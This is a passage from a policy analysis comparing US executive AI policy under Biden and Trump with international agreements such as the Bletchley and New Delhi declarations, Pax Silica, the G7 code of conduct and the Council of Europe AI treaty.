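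The third announcement concerned military AI, which the Bletchley Declaration leaves out. In February 2023 the United States had issued a Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its norms include obeying the laws of war, training the people who use military AI, building in safeguards, and putting new capabilities through rigorous testing and legal review. Like the Bletchley text, it is not binding. Harris said in her speech that 30 countries had joined, but the fact sheet names 31 besides the United States. By October 2024, 56 states had endorsed it.

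Britain's statement on civilian risks drew a politically diverse group, while the American declaration on weapons drew mostly European states and close partners. Only ten of the 31 countries that endorsed the American text were also at Bletchley, nearly all of them American allies. China, India, Brazil and Israel endorsed the Bletchley text but were not among the 31, so China, the main military rival of the United States, had agreed to none of the American norms.

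### Four phrases of the Declaration and the order

Four phrases from the Declaration, as the UK government published it, show how far American policy already matched what governments agreed at Bletchley.

| Phrase in the Declaration | Nearest provision of the order | How close |
|---|---|---|
| "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" | Section 4.2: reports on tests for cyber and biological dangers, and a lower compute threshold for biological data | Close |
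| "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities" | Section 4.2: reports on training, security and test results | Partial: reports went to the government, not the public |
| "tools for safety testing" | Section 4.1: NIST to write red-team guidelines, and the Energy Department to build evaluation tools, within 270 days | Close |
| "intensify and sustain our cooperation, and broaden it with further countries" | Section 11: the State Department to expand talks with allies and partners | Partial: no shared work on frontier risk |

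The third row is perhaps the best example of what the order added. The order directed the Secretary of Energy to develop tools to assess, at a minimum, whether a model's outputs might pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. It also called for tools that could assess the models expected in the near future. By October 2024 the department had used its tools to test models' risk to nuclear security.

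Section 11 of the order describes cooperation with "allies and partners", a narrower group than the one at Bletchley. The order's statement of principles says the government will promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". That wording could include China, but none of the tasks with deadlines in section 11 involves talking to it.

The order has no real counterpart to the Declaration's promise to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". It did call for a global research agenda, but that agenda was about developing and adopting AI safely abroad, including AI's effects on jobs. The order did not instruct any agency to contribute to a shared assessment of frontier risks, such as the report that Bengio went on to chair. The Declaration, in turn, has no equivalent to the order's reports on computing clusters and cloud customers.

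The order came before the Declaration, so these matches show that the United States could endorse the Declaration without changing its policy, not that it was carrying the Declaration out. The Declaration did nothing to keep that policy in place.

### Supporting Britain or asserting an American lead

In June 2023, well before the summit had a date, Biden and Sunak issued the White House's *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), in which the United States welcomed Sunak's plan for the summit and committed to attend "at a high level". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the executive order said its actions would "support and complement" the British summit, Japan's work in the G7 and India's work in another AI forum. It listed 20 countries, including Britain, and the EU as governments the administration had consulted on AI governance. All but two of the 20 countries attended the Bletchley summit.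 At the summit, Harris thanked Sunak for his "great leadership in bringing us all together" (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*, 2023).

But American officials also made clear that they meant to lead. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023) said Harris's trip was meant to advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI. When Biden signed the order, Harris said America could "build global consensus in a way that no other country can", and in London she offered American domestic policy as "a model for global policy". The briefing before her speech said she would "re-assert" US leadership.

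The Saudi Gazette's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety* (2023) pointed out that the order put the United States at the centre of the debate in the very week when Britain had hoped its summit would be there. Sunak had just promised the "world's first AI safety institute" when US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American one at the summit. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and concluded that the United States was reluctant to cede much of a leadership role to Britain.

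British officials did not complain in public. Sunak told Harris that her speech was "incredibly significant", and a Downing Street source quoted in The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* said of her visit, "It's all part of it", though a host would be expected to speak well of its most important guest. Biden's absence is weak evidence of a snub, because the leaders of France, Germany and Canada were not expected either. The date of the order doesn't prove much either. The administration was already working on a broad AI policy in June, and the G7 leaders published a statement on their own AI process, *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), on the day Biden signed. The administration could reasonably have grouped several AI announcements around a summit that would attract attention anyway.

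Some reporting also exaggerated the difference in substance. ITPro Today contrasted Sunak's "doomsday scenarios" with a White House concerned with "tangible problems" such as bias, lost jobs and national security. That description fits Harris's speech but not section 4.2 of the order, which required developers to provide information about biological weapons and self-replicating models. Section 4.2 was the most specific measure on frontier risk that either government announced that week.

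The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. Most signs of rivalry concern credit and publicity. In practice the American measures helped Sunak's plan, since only Washington could compel American developers to report. But reports under section 4.2 went to the US government, and the section made no provision for sharing them with Britain or anyone else, so British testers still had to rely on voluntary access.

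## The change in US executive policy since January 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Over the next two years his administration relied on voluntary testing instead of compulsory reports, and shifted its diplomacy from common safety principles towards selling American AI abroad and protecting its supply chains. The revocation did not break any commitment in the Bletchley Declaration. Some of the work that Biden began continued under new names, mostly where agencies could do it without Biden's order and the new administration found it useful.

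### What Trump revoked

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), or Executive Order 14148, cancelled 78 items, of which Biden's AI order was the 59th. It gives no reason specific to AI. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". Trump's order also directed two of his senior advisers to review all government actions taken under the cancelled items, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

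Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order, but many accounts credit Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the second order is titled, says in its introduction that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but its instructions to agencies treat Biden's order as already revoked. The OECD (2026) gives the wrong date and effect for the second order in its database of AI policies. Trump also credited the second order with the revocation in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order aimed at state AI laws, although he had correctly named Order 14148 in a White House letter to Congress in March 2025.

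Order 14179 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days. It directed three advisers to identify actions taken under Biden's order that hindered this policy, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. Agencies that could not do so immediately had to grant every exemption the rules allowed until they could. Repealing a federal regulation can take many months, so these exemptions could spare companies a long wait.

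The reports on training plans and safety tests were easy to end because Commerce had collected them on Biden's instruction, and its proposed rule to make them quarterly had not been finalized. None of Trump's later orders on frontier models restores compulsory reporting, and the voluntary scheme he set up in June 2026 would make less sense if developers still had to file the reports.

The presidential instruction behind the plan to make American cloud providers report foreign customers also ended, but the plan's legal basis, a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015, survived. Trump confirmed in his letter to Congress that this emergency "remains in effect". He or a later president could probably order the same reports without declaring a new emergency.

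### What survived

Neither of the January orders mentions the US AI Safety Institute. Both contain a standard clause protecting "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", and NIST probably needed only its ordinary authority to test models with their developers' consent. The institute's formal charter was a national security memorandum. Order 14148 put all of Biden's national security memoranda under review but did not revoke this one.

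The institute became CAISI in June 2025. It has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this testing to the Biden administration. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models.

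The administration kept more of the guidance to agencies than of the demands on companies. Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise, "as necessary", two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, implying that some version of them would remain. In April 2025, NIST reissued its plan for international AI standards with only minor edits.

Trump also initially left in place another of Biden's AI orders, signed on 14 January 2025 to speed up the building of AI infrastructure. Trump's list of 78 includes an order from two days later, so the date does not explain the omission. He revoked the infrastructure order only on 23 July 2025, in an order of his own, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CounselStack. He may have seen less urgency in cancelling it because he also wanted data centres built.

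### Did the revocation break the Bletchley Declaration?

Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 clearly did not breach the wording of the Bletchley Declaration. The Declaration does not mention the order, and it leaves each government to write its own policy on frontier AI. Trump's officials could cite its phrase "pro-innovation and proportionate" to defend the revocation.

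Dropping Biden's reporting requirement without a substitute moved the United States away from the agenda in the Bletchley Declaration, but probably did not breach the declaration. The agenda includes "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities", and the requirement was the American measure that came nearest to this. The governments agreed only that their agenda "will focus on" such policies, and they set no minimum for any country. A signatory that had never required reports was not in breach, so it would be odd if the United States were in breach for requiring them for a while and then stopping.

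Nor could other governments easily complain that they had relied on the reports, since the order never promised to share them.

The four sentences in which the governments "resolve" to act are a better basis for criticism, but they concern cooperation between countries, which a domestic reporting rule hardly affects. The US refusal to sign the Paris summit's declaration three weeks later is harder to reconcile with a promise to intensify cooperation on frontier risks, as is the absence of an American from the scientific report's 2026 panel. But a government can decline to sign one text and still take part in a global dialogue, and in 2026 the administration opened a new channel with China.

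### The Action Plan and AI exports

In July 2025 the White House published the plan that Order 14179 had called for, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its third part covers diplomacy and security under seven headings. Three are about enforcing export controls on chips, closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and getting allies to adopt matching rules. Two more are about exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The last two, on evaluating national security risks in frontier models and on biosecurity, deal with some of the same dangers as Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration. The administration therefore kept much of the earlier concern about misuse but dropped the compulsory reports.

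Alongside the plan, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, one of three orders described in Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The "stack" is everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips and servers to models and applications. Under the resulting American AI Exports Program, industry groups propose complete packages, and the Commerce Department selects some and helps to market them (Davis Polk, 2025). The program aims to give foreign buyers products they can use immediately and to displace those from rival countries.

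A country that buys an American package also takes on some American standards, with no need for a summit. Biden's order had told the State Department to persuade allies to accept common principles, but persuasion is slow and agreement is easy to fake. The plan openly states that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", in a passage reproduced in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

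However, the export programme can only influence its customers, and China is unlikely to buy a package designed to displace its own frontier developers. The programme might reduce the use of Chinese models in other countries, but it gives the US government no say over how Chinese companies test or release those models. Technical standards for servers or networking also don't establish whether a model is safe.

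### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The administration's main agreement with partners on AI, Pax Silica, is about supply chains. The administration launched it in December 2025 to reduce dependence on a few sources of minerals, chips, energy and other AI inputs. Members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

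Reports disagree about the number of signatories. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) cites a Financial Times list of nine countries, which leaves out Singapore. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) gives the State Department's list of ten: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. All but Qatar had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

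The signatories agreed to protect "sensitive technologies", which include goods, software, know-how and manufacturing capability that would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also agreed to protect "critical infrastructure", from ports and energy networks to the digital platforms that coordinate shipments. They called for stronger enforcement of their national rules against theft and undue foreign control, and proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

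The AI security agreement between the US and nine other countries is legally the same kind of instrument as the Bletchley Declaration. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no treaty obligations and imposes no trade restrictions. It also contains no common list of controlled technologies or binding system of export limits on China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report.

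US funding for Pax Silica is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, although the public funding notice listed the programme's estimated total as zero. This discrepancy does not prove the money was unavailable, as Bureaucracy Times notes.

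The Bletchley Declaration addresses the harm that frontier models might cause, including models built by companies in friendly countries, while the San Francisco declaration addresses the risk that others might steal the technology or cut off its supply. A country could meet every aim in the San Francisco text while its developers released untested models. Pax Silica therefore does not replace the cooperation on frontier risks that governments promised in 2023, even though many of the same governments belong to it.

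China's foreign ministry responded on 16 November that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading" the supply chain. The declaration does not name China, but its references to economic coercion and non-market practices are very likely about China.

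### The orders of 2026

In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach to AI regulation, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 2 June Trump issued his main executive measure on frontier models, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its two main parts cover cybersecurity and early government access to models.

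Under the second part, the government develops a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. It uses the results to decide which are "covered frontier models", as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains. Developers can then give the government access to those models before release. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies review and share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

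Summaries of the order differ on when the government would get access to a model. Most put it up to 30 days before public release, while McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* puts it up to 30 days before other partners get access. Companies often let selected customers try a model early, so on McDermott's reading the government would see it before those customers do.

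Industry seems to have influenced the final order. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The signed order has no licensing or permit requirement.

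The June order is weaker than Biden's in that developers can refuse to take part and the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. Biden's order made reports compulsory, and they also covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves. But it only required companies to hand over the results of their own tests. Trump's order is stronger here because it lets the government test the model itself, which is closer to what Sunak had wanted when he complained about companies marking their own homework. The value of this testing depends on whether a company with a worrying model still chooses to submit it.

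On 29 September, Trump signed a second order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. The new name may cause some confusion, because researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. Order 14179 took its definition of AI from a federal statute, which an executive order cannot amend. Laws that refer to "artificial intelligence" will keep that wording until Congress changes them.

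On the same day, Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He named no members but said he would soon appoint a new official to lead White House AI policy (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is unclear whether this force replaces the board. Either body could advise the president and coordinate agencies, but would need statutory authority to fine a developer or block a release.

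### The administration's reasons and its critics

In the December 2025 order, Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That seems inconsistent with the reporting requirement, which applied only to the largest models and clusters and let a company release a model regardless of its test results. The complaint makes more sense if the administration feared what reporting would lead to, since a government that collects alarming test results will come under pressure to act on them and might introduce a licensing system. In September 2026, Vance was still saying that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

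The administration's main reason for the change is competition with China. The Action Plan describes a race for global dominance in which the winner gains economic and military advantages and control of standards. On this view, speed matters, and so does keeping American technology from China. But revoking the whole order also removed the instruction to make cloud providers report foreign customers. That requirement would have served the second aim by showing Washington when a Chinese company trained a large model on American machines.

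Critics also doubt that the strategy will win over partners. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* says the plan describes partners mostly as potential customers or as "obstacles to be brought into compliance", with penalties for allies that do not match American controls. The reaction in Europe partly supports this view. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration soon after the first group, but 凤凰网 reported that some EU members worried its broad terms would limit their freedom to regulate. Still, nine governments, including India, signed with Washington, so the approach has hardly isolated the United States.

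The administration also distrusts global regulation. According to Just Security, it complains in the Action Plan that the UN and other bodies have proposed rules and "codes of conduct" that run against American values, and alleges Chinese interference in them. China's plan, by contrast, calls for a widely recognised framework for AI safety and does not mention the United States. Tech Policy Press objects that the American plan hardly uses the word "governance" except in connection with countering China. The administration is right that an international body can spread rules Washington dislikes, but most such texts are not binding, so the United States risks little by joining the talks. If American officials stay away, China will find it easier to shape the result.

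### How long executive commitments last

Developers first had to report under Biden's order in late January 2024. Trump revoked the order less than a year later, on 20 January 2025. Another government that had planned around those reports would have had no legal grounds for complaint and no way to ensure that they continued. Congress could have protected the reporting requirement by statute, but it did not.

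The testing that survived had the advantages of relying on agreements with companies rather than on an order, and of fitting the new president's interest in national security. Work on bias and discrimination, which Harris had included in the institute's role in 2023, did not appeal in the same way to an administration that wanted AI free of "engineered social agendas". Governments that want American cooperation to outlast an election might do best to look for projects that both parties would defend on security grounds. However, the surviving testing is also the part of the policy that binds developers least, because companies can leave a voluntary arrangement.

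US AI policy can change during a presidency as well as between presidencies. Trump moved from cancelling compulsory reports to asking for early access to models in about sixteen months, and industry reportedly helped to change the early-access policy in under two weeks. The next president could revoke the June order in one line of a long list, as Trump did with Biden's, and could withdraw from the San Francisco Declaration without asking the Senate.

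Exports may be harder to undo, because once a foreign customer has built data centres around American chips and software, its contracts and running costs do not depend on who is president. Pax Silica could also gain some support in Congress. A Senate committee has called for a State Department strategy on it, though Bureaucracy Times notes that this is committee guidance, not an enacted requirement.

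## Summits, the United Nations and the G7 since Bletchley

Governments have held three more AI summits since Bletchley, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. The number of countries endorsing the summit texts rose from 28 at Bletchley to 89 in New Delhi, but the texts now barely address severe risks. The G7 has written a code for developers, the Council of Europe has drafted a treaty, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular global meeting on AI.

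| Summit | Main government text | Endorsed by | Content on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Recognises possible "catastrophic" harm; agenda of research and national policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Safety as one of three themes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Plan to define thresholds for severe risks |
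| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | One paragraph on trust and safety; no severe risk named |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | One short section on security; "safety" and "risk" do not occur |
| Geneva, June 2027 | None yet | | |

### Seoul and the plan for risk thresholds

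South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) and a statement of intent on safety science, which led to a network of testing institutes. The same 11 governments had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. A group of AI companies also made safety commitments.

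The next day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be "severe without appropriate mitigations", in the words of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example of such a risk. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) lists another, a model's ability to evade human oversight.

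This went further than the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had resolved to act on frontier risks "as appropriate" without saying when action would be appropriate. If governments had agreed, for example, that a model crosses a risk threshold when it lets a biology student complete a dangerous laboratory procedure that normally takes an expert, they could have tested models for that ability. A government that ignored a positive result would then have been expected to explain why. But the ministers only agreed to develop proposals over the following months, and each country was to manage the risks within its own jurisdiction.

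MLex reported that China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join either, while Mexico and New Zealand joined without having endorsed the declaration. China had also stayed out of the testing statement at Bletchley, so this was the second time it had endorsed or discussed general principles but not joined a more specific text.

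### Paris and the shift to "action"

France had already chosen a different emphasis by the time of the Seoul summit. In the text issued at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), six months before Donald Trump won re-election, leaders wrote that they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit". The turn away from safety therefore began before the change of government in Washington, though that change made it sharper.

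The Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, was also much larger. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, put attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The larger size made consensus harder but helped President Emmanuel Macron attract investors, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

The AI Action Summit (2025) statement lists six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without concentrated markets, jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second. In a later paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", which usually means disinformation. They do not mention biological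 weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control, and the statement omits the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

The published list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. News reports put the total at 60 or 61. China signed, as did India, which co-hosted the summit. Most of the attention went to the United States and Britain, which did not sign, but four other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are also missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

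People worried about severe risks had their own objections to the statement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign such a vague statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. Discussion of losing control of AI continued at side events, mostly without the leaders.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

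In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain had not signed because, although the government agreed with much of the declaration, it found that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions around national security. At the summit, Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington and said the decision was based on national interest, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

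Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's credibility on safety at risk. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed it as a way to keep working closely with the United States.

The text supports the official reason, since it contains almost nothing on national security. Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration a year later is harder to explain, because that declaration contains no more on global governance than the earlier text and very little on security. Perhaps ministers had decided that refusing to sign achieved nothing. But Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, and two cases are too few to rule out American influence.

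The American government did not explain why it declined to endorse the Paris statement, as the Law Gazette noted. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The same administration endorsed the New Delhi text, which omits most of the material it reportedly objected to in Paris. That text contains nothing on gender equality or human rights and no commitment to the UN's plans for AI. It still includes energy efficiency, but mainly as a matter of building affordable systems. The comparison is rough, but it seems likely that the administration objected to the wording in Paris and not to joint texts in general.

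Vice President JD Vance's speech is the best public evidence of American thinking at the time. Vance told the other leaders that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, which he described as the theme of an earlier summit (The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He then set out four priorities for the administration: keeping American AI technology the "gold standard worldwide", avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and making it a source of jobs for American workers (summarised in the law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, 2025).

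Much of the speech was about Europe. Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for making American companies police misinformation, and the EU's data protection law for burdening small firms. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) quotes him warning foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also warned countries against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian states, an obvious reference to China. He left before von der Leyen spoke for the EU.

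Vance argued that safety rules tend to protect the companies that ask for them, because a large firm can afford to comply and a new competitor cannot. This is a fair point about data protection law, which applies to nearly every business with customers in Europe. It is much weaker against the thresholds discussed in Seoul, which would have applied only to the most capable models, because a company that can afford to train such a model can also afford to test it. Near the end of his speech, Vance added that safety concerns would not disappear entirely, according to a lightly corrected transcript (lmmx, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025), but he did not name any that governments should deal with together.

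### New Delhi

India opened its February 2026 summit to the public, and some 300,000 people came. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from Brookings, an American think tank, described it as closer to a trade show than a policy conference. The summit's main theme was how countries without frontier developers could get access to AI and adapt it to their own languages and public services.

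The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven topics, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. They note that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important", without identifying any. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

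The governments mostly "take note of" new voluntary projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. One of the projects, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice that might help a government with few experts evaluate models. The governments "recognize" its development, but none promises to use it.

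By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development, had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91 endorsers, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and Russia endorsed it, as did all of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration except Nigeria and Turkey.

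Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He accused international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". A focus on "speculative risks", he said, protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered those countries American technology, with new financing and volunteer technical help, as a better route to independence.

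Kratsios also warned governments against international projects that are merely symbolic or that take away their independence. The New Delhi declaration seems symbolic in this sense, since it commits nobody to anything, yet the United States endorsed it. Brookings suggested that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. That is a reasonable reading, but endorsing such an undemanding text is only slight evidence of openness. This administration has not been offered a voluntary text on severe risks at any summit, so it is unclear whether it would accept one.

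### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The next summit will be held at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss communications office's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026) lists the summit's two priorities as using AI for prosperity and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN for ten years, will help set the summit's direction and bring in senior participants. The Swiss government expects to spend about six million francs and has said that sponsors will have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

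The summit's official description includes the word "safe" again, but Switzerland does not seem to want strong rules. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that international governance of AI is good if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). The organisers say they have left the programme open so that they can respond to new developments, and they are inviting governments, companies and researchers to hold preparatory events. A government could therefore still try to revive the Seoul thresholds.

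### The G7's code of conduct

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, produced the text most directly aimed at frontier developers. Its members began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers that October. The code's 11 recommended actions include identifying and reducing risks before and after release, watching for misuse, reporting publicly on what systems can and cannot do, protecting model weights, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The risks developers should examine include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves.

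The code is voluntary. To make companies' practices easier to see, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced a reporting system around the time of the Paris summit. Developers answer a common set of questions about matters such as how they assess risks and secure their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. It does not inspect the companies, so readers have to judge whether to believe what developers say. Because the questions are the same for every company, readers can compare answers and spot omissions more easily.

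Researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology evaluated the answers and recommended ways to improve them. A second version of the reporting system was in preparation in early 2026 and due to adopt some of those recommendations, according to Brookings. The code's main weakness is its limited reach. Other countries can support it, and several dozen have joined a "friends group" that Japan started, but China is outside the G7 and had no part in writing it.

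### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drafted the only binding treaty among these texts. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Ten parties signed that day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. Signing does not bind a state to carry out the treaty, which enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. By mid-2025 nobody had ratified it.

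States that ratify must manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must document and monitor those risks and, "where appropriate", require testing before a system's first use. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, and give people affected by AI decisions a way to complain. These duties are more definite than anything in the summit texts.

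However, Article 3 contains wide exemptions. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention's principles apply in full to public authorities and companies working on their behalf. For other private companies, a government can either apply the same principles or address the risks by "other appropriate measures".

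Suppose a laboratory in a ratifying country trains a model that can find serious software flaws, and keeps it for internal use. The research exemption would probably cover the model until the laboratory offered it to someone, unless its tests affected other people's systems. If the laboratory then supplied the model only to an intelligence agency, the national security exemption could apply. If it sold the model to the public, the government would have to address the effects on human rights, but could do so through an existing law or even guidance. The convention is therefore weak on the dangers discussed at Bletchley, although it is a serious instrument for cases such as biased decisions on welfare benefits.

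The Biden administration signed for the United States. The Trump administration could seek ratification, but Kratsios's speech in New Delhi makes that very unlikely.

### The UN's resolutions, panel and Global Dialogue

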